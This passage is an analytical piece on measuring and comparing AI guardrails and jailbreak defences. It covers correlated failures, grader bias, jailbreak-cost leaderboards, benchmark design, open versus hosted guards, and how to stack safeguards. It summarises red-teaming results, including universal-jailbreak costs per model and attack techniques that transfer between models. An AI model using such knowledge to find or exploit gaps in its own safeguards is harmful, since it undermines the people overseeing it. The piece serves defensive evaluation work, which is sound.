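A standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two failure rates, here 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points, and ρ is the correlation between the models' failures. The last term is zero when the models are tested on separate requests, but usually not when they are tested on the same ones, because models tend to fail on the same requests.

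| 200 requests, failure rates of 10% and 5% | Separate requests | Same requests, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 95% range for the true difference | −0.1 to 10.1 points | 1.3 to 8.7 points |
| Requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference | About 430 | About 230 |

With separate requests, the five-point gap could be pure chance. With the same requests, the second model is very probably safer.

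The first model fails on 20 requests and the second on 10. If ρ is 0.5, they fail together on seven or eight, and those requests don't help rank them. That leaves about 15 requests on which only one model fails, and the first model fails on 12 or 13 of those. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on only one request, leaving 28 on which only one fails, 19 for the first model and 9 for the second. The difference is ten requests either way, but it varies more by chance when it comes from 28 requests than from 15.

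The correlation that makes stacked systems less effective therefore makes a comparison between them more precise. If these two systems were layers around one application, ρ = 0.5 would let 3.8% of the requests past both, instead of the 0.5% expected if their failures were independent. Whether the correlation comes from hard requests or from a shared flaw doesn't matter for ranking them.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for tests of ability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests such as programming and mathematics. On many of the tests, the difference between two models' scores varied by chance about as much as one model's score. If the models were independent and similarly accurate, the variance of the difference would be twice that of one score, so the result implies a correlation of about 0.5. Wang suspects the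 pattern is so regular because developers use similar data and methods. The correlation may be different for safety tests.

Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, testing two models on separate sets of problems can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Using the same problems for both lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging should help in safety tests too, since nearly one in five jailbreaks in the study by Angell and colleagues got scores ranging from 0 to 1 on the same model.

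### When the same test still misleads

Two studies can use the same requests and still measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had only one. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the figures don't show which attack is better.

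They then tested Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in another large study, without any attack. They sent each harmful request 50 times, with the randomness setting turned up high, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the other study had reached 88%, though with a different grader. Some of that study's "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

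Even when one grader scores both systems, it can create a false difference between them if its error rates differ. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time. On the first model's answers, the grader catches 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. On the second model's, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Adding more requests can make the result more misleading, because the standard error shrinks and the false difference looks more certain.

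Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 noticed that their graders often mistook one of its safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made such mistakes with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each system it judges, which requires people to label a sample of each system's answers.

### Checking a developer's claims

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open guard by running it themselves. Artificial Analysis tested a range of open guards, and OpenAI's hosted moderation service, on the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It did this in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards were among those tested, and says its analysis was independent. It published the settings and the exact instructions it gave each guard, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the test.

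Publishing the method also lets readers see choices that affect the ranking. Artificial Analysis weighted results from the three datasets equally, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count for as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat. It also gave Google's ShieldGemma a broader definition of harm than the four categories Google built it for. Both choices are defensible, but another tester could reasonably choose differently and get a different order.

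Closed models are harder to audit, but outsiders can still attack them all in the same way. The research nonprofit FAR.AI did this with four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not how they rank against competitors'. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, then estimated how much an attacker using it would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

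| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

The developers of several of these models have since released newer ones. The costs also depend on the toolkit, and FAR.AI reports that an expert who learns from each attempt could find many more jailbreaks in some models. Even so, the gap between $58 and $14,000 is too large for small flaws in the method to explain, and users could not have learned of it from the developers' separate reports.

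MLCommons tests a wider range of systems with its benchmark AILuminate, which Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate* as the first comprehensive industry standard of its kind. According to MLCommons, evaluator models flag answers as breaking a written standard, and the system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each kind of hazard. The grades generally depend on how the system compares with two reference systems. This makes them easy to interpret, but a system with a safety gap can still get a good grade if the reference systems have the same gap.

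MLCommons has also built a version of its safety benchmark that adds jailbreaks. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that, in the first results, 35 of 39 text models got a lower safety grade under attack, and the average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points. The results provide some evidence about the industry but can't be used to audit a product, because *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* leaves out the models' names. MLCommons also keeps the attacks secret and considers its evaluators' error rates too high for important decisions. The first release covered only single messages in English.

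Shared software makes it easier to repeat a test exactly. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for writing a test's questions, instructions and scoring rules as code that others can run on another model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), from the maintainers of a public collection of Inspect tests, describes tools that compare two models question by question, as in the example above. It warns that leaderboards that rank models by average score alone present every difference as meaningful.

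Government institutes have also tested models together. In 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported a first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Because the institutes all tested the same model, any disagreement between their results would point to their methods or to chance. Such exercises help institutes prepare to test safeguards, because a developer can more easily dismiss an unfavourable result if another institute would have measured it differently.

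### What small developers gain

Few small companies could collect enough harmful messages to test a guard properly. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of the test items are toxic. At that rate, a company would have to label about 3,300 user messages to find the 230 harmful ones needed to distinguish a guard that misses 10% of harmful messages from one that misses 5%. A public test set saves companies that work, and an open guard saves them the larger cost of training their own.

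Trying several guards also used to take programming work, because most have their own input and output formats. *Introducing any-guardrail*, an article from Mozilla.ai, presents free software that hides these differences, so a developer can switch guards by changing a name in the code. Mozilla.ai reports a common complaint that guards work badly for a particular company, either because their harm categories don't fit or because the company's text differs from their training data. With easy switching, a company can test several guards on the same sample of its own messages and keep the one that works best. But the switching software is another component that many applications may share, as LiteLLM was.

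A published minimum standard also helps a company that can't judge safeguards itself. FAR.AI has written one for leading models, based entirely on defences that some developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. A small company could also require it when choosing a language model for its product.

### Why no guardrail is finished

Even a well-tested guard will probably need repairs for as long as anyone uses it. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a mathematical argument for this. NIST, the US government's standards institute, where Vassilev is a scientist, announced the work in June 2026 after a journal had published it. According to the announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

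The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Take a forbidden prompt x and a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits". The proof has three steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
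2. Suppose some checker could prove the statement for one of them. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs and print the first prompt for which a proof exists.
3. That program needs only enough space to write down n, plus a fixed amount for the search. A million takes 20 bits to write, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. But it prints a prompt that supposedly no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't prove these true statements.

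The checker can't prove how short a description of the prompt can be. Whether the prompt is harmful is a separate question, and a guard can block a message without knowing the shortest program that prints it. The proof doesn't show that some harmful prompt defeats every guard. A guard that blocks every message would be useless as a product, but it is a counterexample to the claim as NIST states it.

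Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. With that limit, however, the number of possible prompts is finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to go through them all, which is a strong practical obstacle but different from Gödel's.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related limit for programs that AI assistants write. One example is a program that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and does something forbidden only if it finds one. It is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. A gatekeeper that approves only what it can prove safe has to refuse this program, and Pérez-Acle shows that every gatekeeper that rules out harm in this way also refuses some safe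 programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it and seldom from ordinary ones, so the theorem is a poor guide to how often a gatekeeper would fail in normal use.

Neither theorem gives much information about how many gaps a particular guard has or how hard they are to find. The better argument for continuous repair is that researchers keep getting past guards that did well on earlier tests. Vassilev recommends that developers constantly attack their own systems, update the guardrails whenever they find a new adversarial prompt, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding the next gap take more resources than attackers have.

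A shared guard could make it cheaper to find gaps. If 100 companies that each spend £10,000 a year testing their own guards used the same guard and pooled the money, that guard would get £1 million of testing a year instead of £10,000. But a company benefits from the testing whether or not it contributes, so many would probably leave it to others.

### What it takes to repair a gap for everyone

A gap gets fixed for everyone only if somebody reports it, the developer releases a better version and users install it.

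The provider of a hosted guard can easily collect reports of mistakes because it can see the messages its customers send. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this general kind at IBM. Small detectors look for things such as self-harm, health advice or personal information, and IBM updates them periodically with data from real use and a limited amount of human review. The detectors work independently, so IBM should be able to improve one without disturbing the others. The developer of an open guard normally doesn't see users' messages, so it depends on users to report mistakes. The most useful reports may contain private conversations.

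Developers release better versions of open guards, as Meta has with Llama Guard, but a new version can introduce failures while fixing old ones. Testing both versions on the same items makes new failures easier to detect. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 100 fraud requests, and the new one misses ten of those 20 and catches everything else. The ten-point improvement would have a standard error of five points if the versions were tested on separate sets of 100 requests, but three points if they were tested on the same set. With a shared set, the developer can also list every item that the old version caught and the new one misses, which an average score would hide.

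How quickly applications update can matter more than how quickly the developer repairs a guard. Suppose 100 applications use a guard with a newly discovered gap, and the developer takes ten days to fix it. If the guard is hosted, the fix reaches every application at once, and the gap lasts for 1,000 application-days (100 applications for ten days each). If the guard is open, each application must update its own copy. If half of the remaining applications do so every 30 days, the total is about 5,300 application-days, more than four fifths of which come after the fix is available. Repairing the open guard in one day instead of ten would reduce that total by only 17%.

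IBM's periodic updates and Meta's new releases are general upkeep, which is easier than getting a fix for one reported gap to every user. FAR.AI's results suggest that fixes don't spread on their own when developers keep their safeguards separate. Some of its successful jailbreaks used techniques that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes. Every weakness it found in the models it tested had a known defence that other developers were already using. A common guard could at least have brought those defences to all its users in one release.

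Shared tests also need updating and correcting. MLCommons plans to add new attack techniques to its jailbreak benchmark regularly, and correcting a mislabelled item in a public test corrects it for everyone who uses the current version. But each change makes new scores hard to compare with older ones, because a model that does worse on the new version may have faced harder attacks. Running some older systems on the new version makes the comparison possible again.

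### Does openness help attackers more than defenders?

Anyone who can inspect a guard to check it can also look for a way past it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured one small part of this problem in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, first released in November 2025. They tested how well nine kinds of attack transfer from one image classifier to another, using 181 models, some with defences.

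On average, undefended source models worked best against undefended targets. Defended sources worked best against defended targets, as in the earlier studies of hardened image models. On one set of small pictures, defended models had an error rate of 12.3% without an attack. The most damaging attack raised this to 15.7% when the attacker used an undefended source and to 29.5% with a defended one. An attacker therefore has a reason to find out whether the target has a defence.

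Fenaux and colleagues compared two games to estimate how much attackers gain from knowing the defender's choice in advance. In the first, attacker and defender choose at the same time, and the defender may leave some models undefended to keep the attacker guessing. In the second, the defender announces its choice before the attacker moves. The announcement helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the announcement made no difference on the small pictures and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on the larger ones.

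Fenaux and colleagues show that even a minor disclosure can harm security, but the harm they measured is tiny, because most defenders in the game would choose a defence anyway and a sensible attacker would assume so. Choosing the right source model helped the attacker far more, by up to 12.6 points.

The study barely covers the larger disclosure of releasing a guard for download. An attacker with a private copy can try as many messages as they like without anyone seeing the failed attempts, whereas the provider of a hosted guard can notice a customer whose messages keep getting blocked and limit or close the account. This is probably the greatest security drawback of an open guard, and it is worse when many applications use the guard, because an attack found on the private copy can then be used against all of them.

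Openness also has a large benefit, because researchers can run the models themselves. That is how they found that many guards are weak in African languages and that Llama Guard 4 has a privacy gap. A closed guard may have just as many gaps, but its customers are less likely to hear about them. Outside scrutiny improves safety only if someone then fixes the problems it finds, though, and open guards are weak in this respect.

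A test can also be only partly open. Artificial Analysis disclosed everything needed to repeat its test, while MLCommons publishes its method but withholds the attacks, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Keeping test items secret protects them from attackers and from developers who would tune their products to the test, but it also means outsiders have to trust whoever runs it.

Known gaps are harder to repair in open guards than in hosted ones. Attackers can compare an open guard's new release with the old version for clues to the weakness it fixes, and thousands of applications may still be running the old version. A hosted provider can replace the guard for all its customers before disclosing the gap.

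## How to vary safeguards while keeping tests common

AI safety could work like a crash-test programme, in which every car hits the same barrier at the same speed but manufacturers can build different cars. To compare two guards or check a developer's claim, outsiders need common test items, scoring rules and a reporting format, but they don't need every developer to use the same guard, training data or thresholds. Sharing those components spreads blind spots from one application to another.

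### What a common test has to fix

Scoring rules may be the hardest part to agree on. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a check of 1,420 apparent errors by its guard against the developers' own written rules. It attributes 77% of the apparent misses, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms, to mislabelled benchmark items. One benchmark, for example, labelled the request "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

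Many of the corrections look right, but the 3.1% isn't comparable with a rival's uncorrected score. A developer that reviews only its own guard's apparent errors also misses wrong labels that its guard agrees with. It would be fairer for whoever runs the test to correct the labels once and rescore every guard.

A common reporting format can leave developers free to choose their own thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compared several classifiers, each set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Developers could report miss rates at that setting and still use a stricter or looser one in their products. The format should also include each guard's verdict on every item, so outsiders can count the items that two guards both miss.

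### Private test items

A tester can prevent overfitting by keeping the test items private and regularly replacing some of them. If the tester replaces 250 of 1,000 items each year, the 750 that remain can be used to compare scores from one year to the next. Publishing the 250 retired items lets outsiders check the labels.

Private items also help detect overfitting. A tester could write 1,000 harmful requests and publish a random half. If a guard misses about 10% of such requests, its miss rates on the two halves would typically differ by about two percentage points by chance. A miss rate more than four points higher on the private half would therefore suggest that the developer had tuned the guard to the published half. This check can't detect failures on kinds of harm that neither half includes.

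There is little direct evidence on how private test items change safety scores. Cunningham and colleagues came close to a private test by using about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never appeared in the classifiers' training data. Leaving out all of an attacker's work is stricter than leaving out random messages, since one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. But the developers ran this test on their own classifiers. They also used the same exchanges to set the weights for combining two classifiers, which gives the combinations a slight advantage.

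The tester has to keep paying people to write and label new items. The items are also hard to keep secret when testing a hosted guard, because its provider receives every item the tester sends. The tester has to limit submissions too, because developers who can submit as many versions as they like can still publish the luckiest score.

### Training data from a developer's own rules

A developer can avoid inheriting another team's definition of harm by writing its own. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method in which the developer writes rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow, a language model generates examples of both, and a classifier trains on the examples. The developer can change the rules to produce a new classifier, as the researchers did to switch theirs to chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers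 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the method to an open guard. Its developers wrote 46 policies, divided them into 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million examples. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary, so the guard can't succeed by reacting to words such as "malware". Other developers who write their own rules may well include harms that HaloGuard's developers missed.

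Training the smaller version took only eight hours on two high-end processors, though writing the rules and generating the data must have taken much longer. In one evaluation, the smaller version flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The developers attribute this mainly to limited data in those languages.

### Custom policies and a company's own categories

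Some guards check content against a policy written by the company that uses them. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. A guard with fixed harm categories is unlikely to flag a refund offer, but an airline could write a rule against it.

Hoover and colleagues tested guards on 543 conversations with rules that had not appeared in training. Their largest model had an F1 of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. Training a smaller model only on custom rules made it better at applying them but worse at general safety. It scored 75.4 on custom rules and 68.0 on WildGuard's general safety test, compared with 33.3 on custom rules and 79.6 on WildGuard when it trained only on general safety data.

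Two companies that give the same guard model different definitions of harm will block different things, but both still depend on that model to understand each message. If it can't recognise a disguised request in Hausa, rewording the policy probably won't help either company.

Roblox, an online games platform, trained its own guard. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe 25 categories that include soliciting donations and directing users to other sites. They also published a test set of 2,872 items labelled by the company's policy experts. On this set, Roblox's guard had an F1 of 79.6, while six other models ranged from 3.5 for Llama Guard 3 to 66.3 for GPT-4o. A version trained without the company's generated data scored 20.3.

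Much of the gap probably reflects scope, since most guards weren't trained to flag profanity or mentions of politicians. Roblox's guard scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation test, 70.3 to 79.4. Seven categories in Roblox's own test set have five or fewer items, too few to measure performance. A company's own test set is useful for showing what a common test leaves out, but companies still need the common test to compare guards for general use.

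### Training guards not to fail together

A more direct approach would be to train several guards together and penalise them whenever they all get the same item wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* lists this as future work and reports no experiments on it. The penalty would have to target shared errors rather than agreement in general, because guards can also disagree more by making additional mistakes.

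The paper does analyse a simpler method, splitting the training data between the guards. In the earlier example, a set of 1,000 examples had a 37% chance of containing none of a rare type. If two guards each train on half the set, the chance that neither half contains the type is still 37%, but the chance that a particular guard's half lacks it rises to 61%. Splitting therefore can't fill a gap in the data, and it leaves each guard weaker by itself.

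Training guards on separate data can help when their errors depend on which examples they saw. In the simplest theoretical setting, where a perfect rule exists, the guaranteed limit on how often two models trained on separate halves of the data fail together is lower than the limit on how often one model trained on all the data fails. Another method reruns a training procedure with new random settings, but the procedure must be so stable that it usually needs far more data than splitting does.

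### Choosing a second safeguard

A company has a guard that misses 5% of attacks and wants to add a second. It has two candidates, and either the existing guard or the new one will be able to block a message.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks it misses on its own | 5% | 10% |
| Correlation (ρ) with the first guard's misses | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attacks that both safeguards miss | 3.1% | 1.2% |
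| Share of the first guard's misses that it catches | 38% | 77% |

The third row comes from the formula for joint misses given earlier. Candidate A looks twice as good on a leaderboard, but about 115 of every 10,000 attacks get through with candidate B, compared with 310 with candidate A. B is the better choice unless its correlation with the first guard is above about 0.4.

The company can't work out from the separate miss rates what share of attacks would get past both safeguards. With either candidate, it could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. To find out, the company has to run the first guard and both candidates on the same attacks and count how many each candidate misses along with the first guard.

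The test also has to be large. With 200 harmful requests, the first guard would miss about ten. Of those, A would miss six and B two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 requests, the first guard would miss about 100, of which A would miss 62 and B 23. The owner of a private test could publish these counts for every pair of guards without revealing any test items.

Anthropic's results suggest that combining different kinds of safeguard can stop more attacks than combining similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe of the protected model's activations with a small separate classifier. This pair let through fewer attacks than either safeguard alone, and fewer than two separate classifiers of different sizes used together. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the small classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.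 All three safeguards were trained on largely the same examples, so the difference probably came from their inputs.

That correlation is between scores, not misses, so it can't be used directly in the formula. The probes in the study of seven stacked safeguards had little effect on attacks, so a probe isn't automatically a good second safeguard. Any estimate from a fixed set of attacks is also optimistic, because real attackers adapt.

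### What variety costs

Adding a second safeguard that can block messages by itself adds false refusals. If the first wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and the second 2%, together they wrongly block between 2% and 3%, depending on how much their errors overlap. The ideal second safeguard would miss different attacks from the first but wrongly block the same harmless messages. In the full stack of seven safeguards, refusals of harmless prompts rose much faster than protection did.

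A company can average the two safeguards' scores instead of letting either one block on its own, then reset the threshold to keep false refusals constant. Cunningham and colleagues held every combination to a refusal rate of 0.1%, and the probe and small classifier still did better together. The joint-miss formula does not apply to averaged scores, so the company has to test the combination directly.

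The compute required depends on how often the most compute-intensive safeguard runs. Anthropic tried four arrangements and paid people to attack them. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Arrangement | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
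| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 28% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe first, with a classifier added for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The last arrangement is by far the cheapest because the probe costs almost nothing to run and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Its security advantage is less certain. At the first arrangement's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about four serious jailbreaks, but there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also used different protected models and some different questions and rewards. The last arrangement also gives up some redundancy, since an attack the probe doesn't flag never reaches the classifier.

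Candidate B shows that a weak home-made safeguard can be useful alongside a strong one, but replacing the first guard with B would double the misses. Small companies would therefore gain more by adding an unusual safeguard to a well-tested one than by building their only guard themselves.

Safeguards may also be less varied than they appear. The three recent guards discussed in this section each have their own rules or categories, but their developers drew on much of the same public material.

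| Guard | What its developers wrote | Public safety data they also used | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard (*HaloGuard 1.0*) | 46 policies | WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, mainly for realistic phrasing | Qwen3.5 |
| Roblox Guard (Nandwana and colleagues) | 25 harm categories | WildGuard, Aegis and BeaverTails, about 55% of examples | Llama 3.1 8B |
| DynaGuard (Hoover and colleagues) | 40,000 policies, mostly with AI help | WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, half the examples in the first training stage | Qwen3 |

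All three used WildGuard and Aegis data. Roblox's guard performed far worse without its generated examples, which shows that a company's own data can matter a great deal, but only for harms that the public data leave out. The three may have the same gaps on harms that the public data cover.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* shows why a common base model can also undo the benefit of training guards separately. Suppose each base model has a 10% chance of a blind spot for some type of request. Guards built on a model with the blind spot miss 90% of those requests, and other guards miss 1%, so each guard misses 9.9% on average. About 1% of the requests get past both guards if their base models were trained separately, but about 8% get past both if they share a base model, even if their developers fine-tuned them independently.

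Companies can ask vendors which base models and datasets their guards use, but the answers may leave out a connection between two guards, such as whatever explains why the Google and Writer models described earlier made nearly identical mistakes. Companies would find such a connection only by running both guards on the same inputs.
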